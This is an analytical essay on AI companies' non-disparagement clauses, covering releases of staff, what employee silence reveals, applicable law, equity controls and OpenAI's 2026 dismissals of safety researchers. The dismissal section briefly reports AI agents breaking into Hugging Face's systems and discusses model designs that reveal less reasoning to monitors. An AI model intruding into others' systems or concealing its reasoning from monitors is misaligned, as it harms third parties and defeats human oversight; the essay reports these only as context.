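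A scandal can also raise the cost of a release. Reporters already investigating the company will look for former employees, whose accounts will get more attention from readers. If the harm per story doubled to $10 million, a release would cost the safe company $4 million and the unsafe one $20 million. With a benefit of $13 million, only the safe company would release its staff. So a release made under pressure can still be informative. But outsiders cannot measure these amounts, and a company that gives way within days has probably decided that refusing would be very expensive. Outsiders should give such a company little credit for the main concession and look harder at the terms its critics were not demanding.

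A company's refusal to release its staff is more informative when the company is under pressure to release them. If it keeps the clause even though doing so costs $13 million, it presumably expects a release to cost more. At the original $1 million per story, that means at least 14 damaging stories, unless its staff are unusually likely to talk.

### Companies with outspoken staff

A company that takes safety seriously may attract people who worry about AI and are willing to say so publicly. According to the Journal's report, Anthropic is known as a haven for researchers worried about AI's potential downsides. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, left in February 2026 and wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from AI. He left partly over the company's decision to change a long-held safety policy.

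Suppose a release adds 60 percentage points to the chance that such people tell each story. The safe company has only 2 stories, but its expected cost is now $6 million, so it refuses. The unsafe company, with an expected cost of $10 million, also refuses. An observer who takes refusal as a sign of guilt would therefore judge the safe company unfairly.

The last row of the table is more troubling, because an unsafe company might have driven out its critics and hired people who care little about AI risk. If a release raised the chance of each story coming out by only 5 percentage points, it would cost that company $2.5 million. The unsafe company would then release its staff while the safe company did not, and anyone who rewarded the release would be rewarding the unsafe one.

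A reasonable reply is that outspoken people are also the ones who most value the freedom to speak. A company that depends on them might gain $8 million from a release, through better hiring and fewer resignations, so it would release them despite the $6 million cost. An unsafe company whose staff do not care about the clause would gain much less, perhaps less than $2.5 million, and would have no reason to act. Whether a release shows that a company takes safety seriously then depends on how each company's own benefit compares with its own cost.

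It is hard to say which effect is larger in practice, but the objection shows that observers should consider who works at a company before they judge its decision. A company with a large and independent-minded safety team risks more by releasing people from non-disparagement agreements than a company whose safety researchers have mostly left.

### What silence proves

Whatever a company's reasons for freeing its staff, outsiders can then learn from what those people say, and also from their silence.

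Suppose, again with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. If its former staff are free to criticise it, she expects them to stay silent in 60 per cent of cases where there is a problem and 95 per cent where there is none. The remaining 5 per cent allows for criticism from people who are mistaken or bear a grudge.

Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would have a problem and 700 would not. Staff who are free to speak would stay silent at 180 of the 300 and at 665 of the 700. Of these 845 companies, 180 have a problem, or about 21 per cent. Silence therefore lowers the observer's estimate from 30 per cent to 21, which is useful but far from proof that all is well. If staff did speak, her estimate would rise to about 77 per cent, because criticism would come from 120 companies with a problem and only 35 without one.

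If staff were still bound, they might stay silent at 98 per cent of companies with a problem and 99 per cent of those without one. That would be 294 of the 300 companies and 693 of the 700, so their silence would leave the observer's estimate that a company has a problem at almost exactly 30 per cent. Before May 2024, therefore, people had little reason to be reassured by the lack of complaints from OpenAI's former employees.

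| Who is silent | Chance of silence if there is a problem | Chance of silence if there is none | Estimate after silence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free staff | 60% | 95% | About 21% |
| Staff who may be free or bound, with equal probability | 79% | 97% | About 26% |
| Free staff whom other restraints keep quiet | 90% | 95% | About 29% |
| Bound staff | 98% | 99% | About 30% |

OpenAI did not say which former employees it had left bound. If an observer thinks a particular person is as likely to be bound as free, that person's silence lowers the observer's estimate by only about half as much as it would if the person were known to be free (second row). OpenAI could have made everyone else's silence more informative by naming the people it had excluded.

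Silent employees also shouldn't each count as separate evidence. Twenty former members of a safety team may know the same facts, have the same friends at the company and fear the same damage to their careers, so if one stays silent, the others probably have similar reasons to do so. Silence would be stronger evidence if it came from people who worked on different projects and now have secure jobs elsewhere. We would learn almost nothing from the silence of people who never saw the safety work.

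How much outsiders learn from a release, both from the company's decision and from what staff say afterwards, depends on how much more likely the release makes staff to speak. If confidentiality and other restraints mean the release makes little difference, an unsafe company can free its staff at little risk, and outsiders learn little from silence afterwards. If the release makes staff far more likely to speak, even a safe company may be unwilling to free them voluntarily, but outsiders would learn a great deal if it did. A law that voided every non-disparagement clause would let the public hear from employees at every company, but it would not show which companies were willing to face criticism, because none would have had a choice.

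## Can a company take the freedom back?

Releasing employees from non-disparagement agreements constrains a company only if it cannot easily restrict them again. A researcher thinking of criticising her former employer has to consider its future managers as well as its present ones, and perhaps a buyer that never promised her anything.

The table ranks five kinds of concession from hardest to easiest to undo, assuming ordinary California contract law applies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

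| Concession | Who could enforce it | What the company would have to do to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed release to a named person | The person, as a complete defence if the company sues | Persuade her to sign a new agreement, normally in return for something |
| Statute | A regulator or the worker, depending on the statute | Persuade a legislature to repeal or override it |
| Public promise not to enforce | People who have relied on it, mainly as a defence | Withdraw it before they rely on it |
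| Published company policy | Mainly the company's own board and officers | Approve and publish a new version |
| Changed template for new contracts | Nobody, until someone signs a contract based on it | Change the template back |

A release is harder to undo than a statutory protection. Once a company releases a researcher from her promise not to disparage it, nobody can revive that promise without her agreement. A company can't repeal a statute, but a legislature can do so without asking her, and AI companies lobby legislatures. A statute, however, also protects people the company has yet to hire.

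### A signed release

Under Section 1541 of California's Civil Code, a written release ends an obligation even if the released person gives nothing new in return, which an oral release would require. Without this provision, the usual rule that a contract needs something in return could have been a problem, because former employees normally give nothing for their release.

Suppose the company sends the researcher a letter that identifies her exit agreement and releases her from its non-disparagement clause. If new managers sue her under the clause five years later, she can show the court the letter, which ended her obligation. A company that buys her former employer cannot enforce the clause either, because it cannot acquire a right that no longer exists.

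OpenAI's memo of May 2024 came close to this. It was in writing and addressed to individuals, but as CNBC reported it, the memo did not mention releasing people or voiding the terms. OpenAI said those things in other statements. A former employee could argue strongly from the memo and those statements that OpenAI meant to end her obligation, though a sentence in the memo releasing her would have settled the question.

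English law is stricter. If the employee gives nothing in return, a release is generally binding only if the company makes it by deed, a document signed with particular formalities. This matters to the Google DeepMind staff in Britain whom Google promised not to pursue, because an executive's assurance is not a deed. Google could give them much greater security by signing a short deed for each person.

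### A promise not to enforce

A promise not to enforce the clause leaves it in the contract, but the promise may still bind the company. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise even if the person who made it received nothing in return, provided that someone else relied on it and would be harmed if it were withdrawn. California courts look for a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and harm resulting from that reliance.

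The researcher's protection therefore depends on when she speaks. Suppose she publishes a critical essay in March because the company has promised not to enforce the clause. In June new managers withdraw the promise, and in July she publishes a second essay. If the company sues over the March essay, she has a good defence, because she relied on the promise when she published it. Her defence of the July essay is much weaker, because she knew by then that the company had withdrawn the promise. A colleague who first spoke in July might have no defence at all, unless he had already relied on the promise in some other way, perhaps by signing a contract to write a book.

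English courts apply a similar doctrine, but they generally treat it only as a defence, and a company can often recover its rights for the future by giving reasonable notice. A former Google DeepMind employee who expects to speak out in several years is therefore less secure than one who has already done so.

Vague promises are also harder to rely on. A former employee who criticised Anthropic's lobbying would have to show that the company's 2024 promise about safety concerns covered the criticism. Former employees would need a lawyer even if they had a good defence, and Sarah Wynn-Williams' dispute with Meta gives them a reason to want more protection than a good legal argument.

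In practice, the risk of bad publicity may protect former employees better than estoppel does. To use the clause again, a company would have to warn former employees or take action against one of them, and either would probably reach the press. OpenAI would also have to explain the reversal to the senators it assured in July 2024. This protection weakens as people forget the original scandal. It is also weak in the cases that most worry a cautious former employee, such as a sale of the company or a complete change of management.

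### The next cohort

A company that removes the non-disparagement clause from its contract template has not promised anyone to keep it out. People who sign the new contract are free to criticize the company, and it cannot add a ban later without their agreement. But the company can put the clause back for the next person it hires, and outsiders might not learn of this for years.

A company can keep its word to every employee it frees and still end up with most of its staff bound, if it quietly restores the clause for new hires. Suppose it frees all 1,000 of its employees, then hires 500 people a year under the restored clause, while a fifth of the original employees leave each year. After three years, 512 of the original employees remain alongside 1,500 newer ones, assuming for simplicity that none of the newer ones has left. Only about a quarter of the staff are then free to criticise the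 company.

All 1,000 of the original employees keep their freedom, including the 488 who have left. But what those 488 know becomes less useful, because they have never seen the models the company is building now. Releasing past employees therefore gives outsiders a lasting source of information about the company's past, though they need the company to keep offering the same terms to learn about its current work.

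Current employees are easier to bind again than former ones. The company can ask the researcher to sign a new agreement when it offers her a promotion or equity. Most Californian employees work "at will", meaning the employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, so she may feel unable to refuse. After she leaves, the company has to offer her something else she wants in return for signing, such as consulting work or a place in a sale of company shares.

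### A published policy

A published policy is harder to take back than a template, but easier than a promise to particular people. It covers future staff, and anyone can notice if the company changes it. But an employee may struggle to enforce it, and companies usually keep the power to revise their policies.

Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would offer them other posts and retraining instead of laying them off, for as long as its business plans allowed. It ended the policy some years later, and former managers sued. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. An AI company whose policy promised never to restrict criticism could probably use the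 same reasoning to impose new terms on people it hired later.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to bind current staff, former staff or job applicants with non-disparagement clauses that "could impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". Under the policy, any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not prevent the person from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. The promise probably dates from version 2.0 of October 2024, since the company's summaries of the two 2025 updates mention no change to it.

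This goes further than just changing the template, because it covers all future agreements and rules out secrecy about the clause. It still allows Anthropic to forbid criticism on other subjects. The policy also lets the company decide what counts as a safety concern. Where the wording is ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

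Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 but kept the non-disparagement promise word for word in the new version, 3.0 (2026). It kept the promise in version 3.1, and the same two sentences appear in version 3.4, the latest version known. Anthropic's summaries of the two versions in between mention no change to employee agreements, and the company is very unlikely to have removed the promise and restored it unaltered within three months.

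| Version | In effect from | Promise on non-disparagement | Related changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Starting point for the comparison | Anthropic must publish changes before they take effect |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Same wording | It may publish changes on the day they take effect |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Same wording | None |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change in the company's summary | The Long-Term Benefit Trust gains powers over outside reviews |
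| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change in the company's summary | None |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same wording | Fewer staff are sure to see full risk reports |

Anthropic could still withdraw the promise without asking its staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. The Trust has no veto over such changes. Under version 2.2, employees would have had some warning, but since February Anthropic has been free to publish a change on the day it takes effect. It must record the change in a public log, so it could not drop the promise secretly without breaking another part of the policy.

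The same rewrite removed a much better-known commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive argued that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

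The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for others to trust or coordinate with it. He gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance, but thought that walking back a promise hurts a company even if the promise was never a hard commitment. Anthropic could answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which it called a "voluntary framework" when announcing the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). That answer is fair, but it also applies to the non-disparagement promise.

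Anthropic has kept that promise so far, but this does not show that a published policy is hard to reverse. The company had a strong reason to drop its pledge to pause training, because a pause could have lost it its position in the industry. Allowing former employees to talk about safety causes it little difficulty from day to day, and no critic is known to have seriously tested the promise. Since Anthropic dropped the published pledge, its record suggests that publication alone would not stop it from reversing this promise too if keeping it became a greater burden.

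The promise can also lose value, even if its wording stays the same, when fewer employees learn anything worth disclosing. Under version 3.0, Anthropic shared its full risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. In July it limited the full reports to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a redacted version, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Staff may still see more than they did in 2025, when most received only summaries of the equivalent reports. But employees who are free to speak and have read only the redacted version may not know what was removed.

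Anthropic enforces the promise mostly through internal channels. An employee who is offered an agreement that breaks the promise can report it anonymously as a breach of the policy, and at least one of the people who can receive such reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has kept to the policy's main procedural commitments, but it does not say whether the reviewers look at employment contracts.

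The outside experts who review Anthropic's risk reports have broader freedom than its staff. Apart from requiring confidentiality, Anthropic promises not to restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct in connection with the review. The company could give employees a similar assurance by removing the words "safety concerns" from its promise to them.

### The legal minimum

Some of the freedom that companies offer is already a legal right. The table lists the main rules as of the end of 2026. The American bill is not yet law.

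| Rule | Who is covered | Which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (United States) | Any individual, including former employees | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff |
| Labour board rulings on severance (United States) | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers | Statements about pay, working conditions and labour disputes | Colleagues, unions, the board and, within limits, the public |
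| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (United States, proposed) | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company |
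| Section 43J, Employment Rights Act 1996 (Great Britain) | Workers, including former ones | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety and some other wrongdoing | The employer and regulators; the public under stricter conditions |
| Whistleblower Directive, for AI Act breaches (European Union) | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer and authorities; the public under stricter conditions |

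Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the agency about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate the rule. OpenAI's whistleblowers based their 2024 complaint on this area of law. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. But only the SEC enforces the rule, and the researcher would have to connect her concern to securities law, for example by showing that the company had misled investors about its safety work.

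The labour board's rulings rest on employees' right to act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the board held that an employer can break the law by offering a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism, even if nobody signs it. That decision overturned two from 2020, and the board reaffirmed its limits in April 2026 in a case involving the telecom retailer Prime Communications. A board with different members could change the rule again. The protection also excludes supervisors and managers, so a senior researcher who runs a team and can hire or discipline its members may not be covered.

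Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier AI developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures in the table. These disclosures must concern a breach of the Act or a specific danger from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who reported a shortage of chips on a safety team would be protected only if she reasonably believed it had led to such a danger or breach. An engineer in another department who found the same evidence might have no protection under the Act, because dealing with such risks is not her job.

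The federal bill would cover more people because it has no such test of job responsibilities. It would also bar employers from using contracts to waive the rights it creates. It was still pending in early November 2026.

European protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act became fully available in August 2026. The Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' serious risks. An employee who believes her company has neglected this duty may therefore be able to report a breach of the law, while in the United States the same conduct might be legal. The Directive also prevents employers from using contracts to waive its protections. But a researcher in San Francisco would have trouble relying on it, even if her employer sells its models in Europe.

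### Does any of this protect criticism in public?

Most of the American rules cover reports to the authorities or within the company. Neither SB 53 nor the SEC's rule protects an employee who takes her evidence to a newspaper, and the federal bill would not change that.

Labour law comes closer to preventing a company from taking the freedom back. If the researcher and her colleagues complained publicly that they lacked the equipment to do their jobs, they could argue that the complaint was about working conditions and therefore protected. That argument would be much harder to make for an essay about whether the company's next model might escape human control. Since 2022, California has also barred employers from using non-disparagement terms to stop staff from discussing acts at work that they reasonably believe are unlawful. This protection is not limited to reports to an authority.

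Britain and the EU allow some disclosures to the public, but only in narrow circumstances. A British worker who goes to the press must generally believe that what she says is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably. Usually she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear that doing so would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The test is looser for exceptionally serious wrongdoing. The EU's conditions are similar, and OpenAI summarises them in the European appendix to its reporting policy.

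Neither system protects opinions as such. A British tribunal would ask what facts the researcher had disclosed and whether they tended to show a danger or a breach of a legal duty. If she could point only to a lawful decision about her team's budget, section 43J would probably not override her non-disparagement clause. None of the rules in the table gives staff a general right to tell the public that their company is lawfully taking too much risk. A company that releases them from non-disparagement agreements therefore gives them a freedom that the law does not, especially in the United States.

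### Could Congress remove state protections?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on the enforcement of most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a pre-emption law since.

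The effect of any future law would depend on its wording. SB 53 would be the most vulnerable state protection, because it applies only to AI developers. Its defenders could say that its whistleblower rules regulate employment rather than the technology, but a company could reasonably argue that a broad ban covered the whole Act. Laws of general application are safer, and the House's version left room for them. California's rule on discussing unlawful acts at work and section 1541 of the Civil Code both apply to shops and hospitals as well as AI companies.

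If Congress pre-empted state laws, it could also replace the protections it removed by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act at the same time. Employees outside California would gain a protection they lack today. If Congress left the bill for later, safety staff in California would lose their most specific protection in the meantime. Neither case would affect a signed release.

### Concessions the law already requires

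Safe and unsafe companies both have to comply with a legal duty, so compliance doesn't distinguish them. OpenAI tells staff in its 2026 policy that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company, which is useful to an employee who did not know her rights. But securities law and SB 53 already protected many such reports, so the statement is weak evidence of the company's character.

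The same applies to Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel, which SB 53 would have required by January 2026 anyway. Anthropic's promise about public safety criticism deserves more credit, because no American law required it and it was in the policy before SB 53 existed. Google's decision to drop the lifetime ban from new contracts also went beyond section 43J, because it lets people who sign those contracts voice opinions after leaving that the section does not protect.

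Timing affects how much a concession reveals. A company takes a risk that its competitors can avoid if it grants a protection before any legislature has proposed one, while a company that grants it a month before the legal deadline may only be preparing to comply. A company's lobbying on the law can reveal more, because lobbying is voluntary. For instance, a company that opposes a whistleblower bill over trade secrets could show that this was its real objection by proposing wording it would accept.

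## What can still keep staff quiet once the clause is gone?

A company that releases its staff from a non-disparagement clause gives up one way of punishing critics. It can still dismiss an employee, sue her for disclosing secrets or make it hard for her to sell her shares. She may also stay quiet to protect her chances of another job in the industry. Several of these pressures are strongest for current employees, who know the most about the company's latest models.

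### Secrets, jobs and careers

Confidentiality agreements keep the most persuasive evidence private. In June 2024, the Right to Warn signatories complained that these agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. Readers had to take much of the accusation on trust. A company can exploit this by challenging a critic to back up her claims, knowing that doing so would breach her contract.

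The agreements also discourage statements that they might not forbid. If the researcher says publicly that her team got "a tiny fraction" of the company's chips, a lawyer could argue either that she was giving an opinion or that she was disclosing a rough version of the 3 per cent figure. A cautious person might therefore say nothing.

A current employee also has to worry about being fired. A company's promise never to sue her for criticism does not protect her job, because most employees in California work at will. If she is fired for what she said, she can do little about it unless a whistleblower or labour law protects her speech.

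Dismissal would also cost her any unvested equity. Suppose each of her units is worth $210, the price per share in OpenAI's late-2024 tender offer (Fortune, 2024). If the company dismisses her three years into her four-year grant, she loses 1,000 units, worth $210,000. A colleague only one year in would lose 3,000 units, worth $630,000. The threat is therefore greatest for recent recruits, and a release from the non-disparagement clause does not reduce it.

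Staff may also stay quiet because they fear for future jobs, though this is harder to assess. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who wants to keep doing this work may soon need a job at a competitor of the company she criticised. The competitor's recruiters might admire her candour or worry that she would criticise them next. There seems to be no good evidence on which reaction is more common. Todor Markov had already moved to Anthropic when he accused Altman of lying to employees, and it is easier to criticise a former employer from a secure job than while looking for one.

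### Control over share sales

Markov's case also shows that equity can discourage criticism without any threat from the company. He was supporting Musk's lawsuit, and he told Fortune that he stood to lose a lot of money if it succeeded. A former employee whose savings are mostly in the company's shares has a financial reason to hope that damaging criticism fails.

OpenAI had more direct control because it decided who could sell. Staff mostly sold their equity through tender offers, in which investors approved by the company buy holdings at a set price. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quoted exit papers under which anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Those who did sign had to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI". The researcher could keep her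 3,000 vested units and still be unable to sell any if OpenAI decided she had broken a policy.

OpenAI had held three tender offers by then. Former employees typically sold months after current staff, and those who had joined competitors had to sell separately, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI explained that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, which in the past had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a good reason to keep a competitor's employees out of the main sale, but it does not explain why someone who refused to sign the exit papers should be unable to sell at all.

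Another provision let OpenAI buy back a former employee's holding whenever it wished, at "fair market value". That phrase alarmed people who had reported each grant to the tax authorities as having a fair market value of $0. OpenAI said that it had never required anyone to sell back equity at $0, and that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. This did not reassure people who feared OpenAI would declare them ineligible. One former employee had asked OpenAI in late May whether it would exclude people from tenders under any circumstances, and said he had received no answer.

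Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over buying back their equity. But OpenAI had just admitted using vested equity to get signatures on lifelong non-disparagement agreements, so its staff had good reason to worry about how it would use that discretion.

OpenAI changed the rules later in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

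| Subject | Earlier rules | Rules announced in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a person could sell | In at least two tenders, $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff | The same limit for both |
| Former staff at competitors | Sold outside the official tender | Can join it on the same terms as other former staff |
| Forced buyback at fair market value | At OpenAI's sole discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise its documents |
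| Too many sellers for the money available | Former staff usually sold months later | Current staff have priority |
| Compliance with company policies, as OpenAI judges it | Required | No change reported |

These were substantial concessions, and OpenAI appears to have kept to the main one. In October 2025 it held a $6.6 billion share sale for more than 600 current and former employees, who could each sell up to $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. There appear to be no reports of OpenAI excluding a critic from a sale since the change.

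Former staff who hold equity still need the company's cooperation to sell it, so they may worry that criticism will get a sale refused. The company decides whether to hold a sale, and WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Insiders Cash-Out $14B Before IPO* (2026) reported that transfers of OpenAI or Anthropic equity still needed company approval. OpenAI could remove most of this worry by promising each holder in writing that it will never refuse a sale because of lawful criticism. If OpenAI goes public, it will lose most of its control over sales once any waiting period ends.

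### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X on 11 September 2026 that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. The day before, his colleague Mikita Balesni had identified himself as an OpenAI employee and written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported both posts after OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had dismissed three people. They were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment, the effort to make AI models act as people intend.

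The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account of what happened. It begins with a dispute over how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers monitor these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

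Balesni circulated the proposal inside OpenAI and by August had written a similar one with colleagues. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation and argued internally that METR needed more access. The two talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the private messaging app Signal.

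On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the team suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the messages the three had exchanged with him on Signal. The investigators found that some of the chats used disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

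Each researcher reported a different explanation.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations; he used disappearing messages | He never shared confidential information, and OpenAI had authorised his contact with Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
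| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels; he used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

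Korbak wrote that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. He thought he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers denied sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

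On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the norms of the time, and that the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts.

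OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the company should preserve monitoring and keep working with outside assessors. KJZZ reported that OpenAI separately said each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

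### What outsiders cannot check

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, argued that OpenAI's reasons for the firings looked like pretexts because they seemed weak and differed for each person, even though OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. OpenAI's comment about Wang gives his argument some support, because if the company had no problem with her access to the inbox, it still has to explain what she did wrong. It may have objected to how she used the access, but it has not said so publicly.

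The same facts fit OpenAI's account. A search for one leak can uncover different breaches by different people, and a company might well dismiss those people together. Korbak and Balesni had criticised the company or the industry openly for weeks, so OpenAI could have punished them for that without searching anyone's phone. But their public posts may have bothered OpenAI less than their arguments for giving outsiders more access, which affected what the company had to reveal.

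Nobody outside the dispute can verify whether any of the three researchers disclosed a secret, who spoke to The Information, or what the larger breach was. Even the people involved may be unable to prove some of it, because messages that might have cleared or incriminated them no longer exist. OpenAI could fairly say that publishing its evidence would expose confidential information and private employment matters, but a company with no evidence could say the same. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and report only whether it supported the dismissals, but no such review appears to have been published.

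The researchers' claim that the dismissals frightened their colleagues is also unverified. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that staff were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He and his co-authors know people at OpenAI well enough to have heard this, but they have a stake in the dispute. Their colleagues have not described these fears publicly under their own names. OpenAI says staff debate safety every day, often very critically.

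Even if OpenAI acted properly, its actions would probably make some employees more cautious. An employee who does not know which rule her colleagues broke cannot be sure that she is following it, so she may avoid outside researchers altogether. She may also hesitate to use her own phone to contact a journalist or a lawyer, since a search for one conversation could reveal others. Nobody is known to have accused OpenAI of looking at unrelated messages, but an employee has to consider that possibility before contacting anyone.

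### An earlier dismissal

OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in April 2024, a month before it released former employees from non-disparagement agreements. He belonged to a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation, and that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

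Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had reprimanded him for a memo he wrote about its poor cybersecurity and shared with the board after a major security incident. He also said that the material he allegedly leaked contained only public information, and that OpenAI had explicitly told him it wouldn't have fired him without the memo. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked bad for the company if true. He cautioned that it was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded in more than a week.

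If Aschenbrenner is right about what OpenAI told him, his case for retaliation is stronger than that of the researchers dismissed in 2026, because the company itself linked his dismissal to a report to its board. The researchers infer a motive that OpenAI has denied. In both cases, OpenAI investigated safety staff who had raised concerns, dismissed them over their handling of information, and published no evidence that would let outsiders judge. The May 2024 release did not limit OpenAI's power to dismiss staff in this way.

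Two cases do not establish a policy of punishing critics. Safety researchers who talk to boards and outside experts are more likely than most staff to be suspected when something leaks, whatever the company thinks of their views. This is still a serious problem for the researchers, because those same contacts help make their criticism useful.

### The case for secrecy

Competitors could save months of work by learning how a company designed its best model. There is also a safety argument for keeping some designs secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's reporting on Astra confused but worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak meant to warn the public about a dangerous technique could prompt competitors to copy it.

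Sharing secrets with an outside group, even a careful one, also gives thieves another place to steal them from. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a group that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so companies have reason to limit what they share with it.

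Internal debate needs some privacy too. Engineers who expect colleagues to pass on their messages will be less willing to put things in writing, including that a safety test went badly. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". That is reasonable, but employees also need to trust the company. They will admit a mistake, or pass on bad news from an outside expert, only if they trust the company not to treat this as misconduct.

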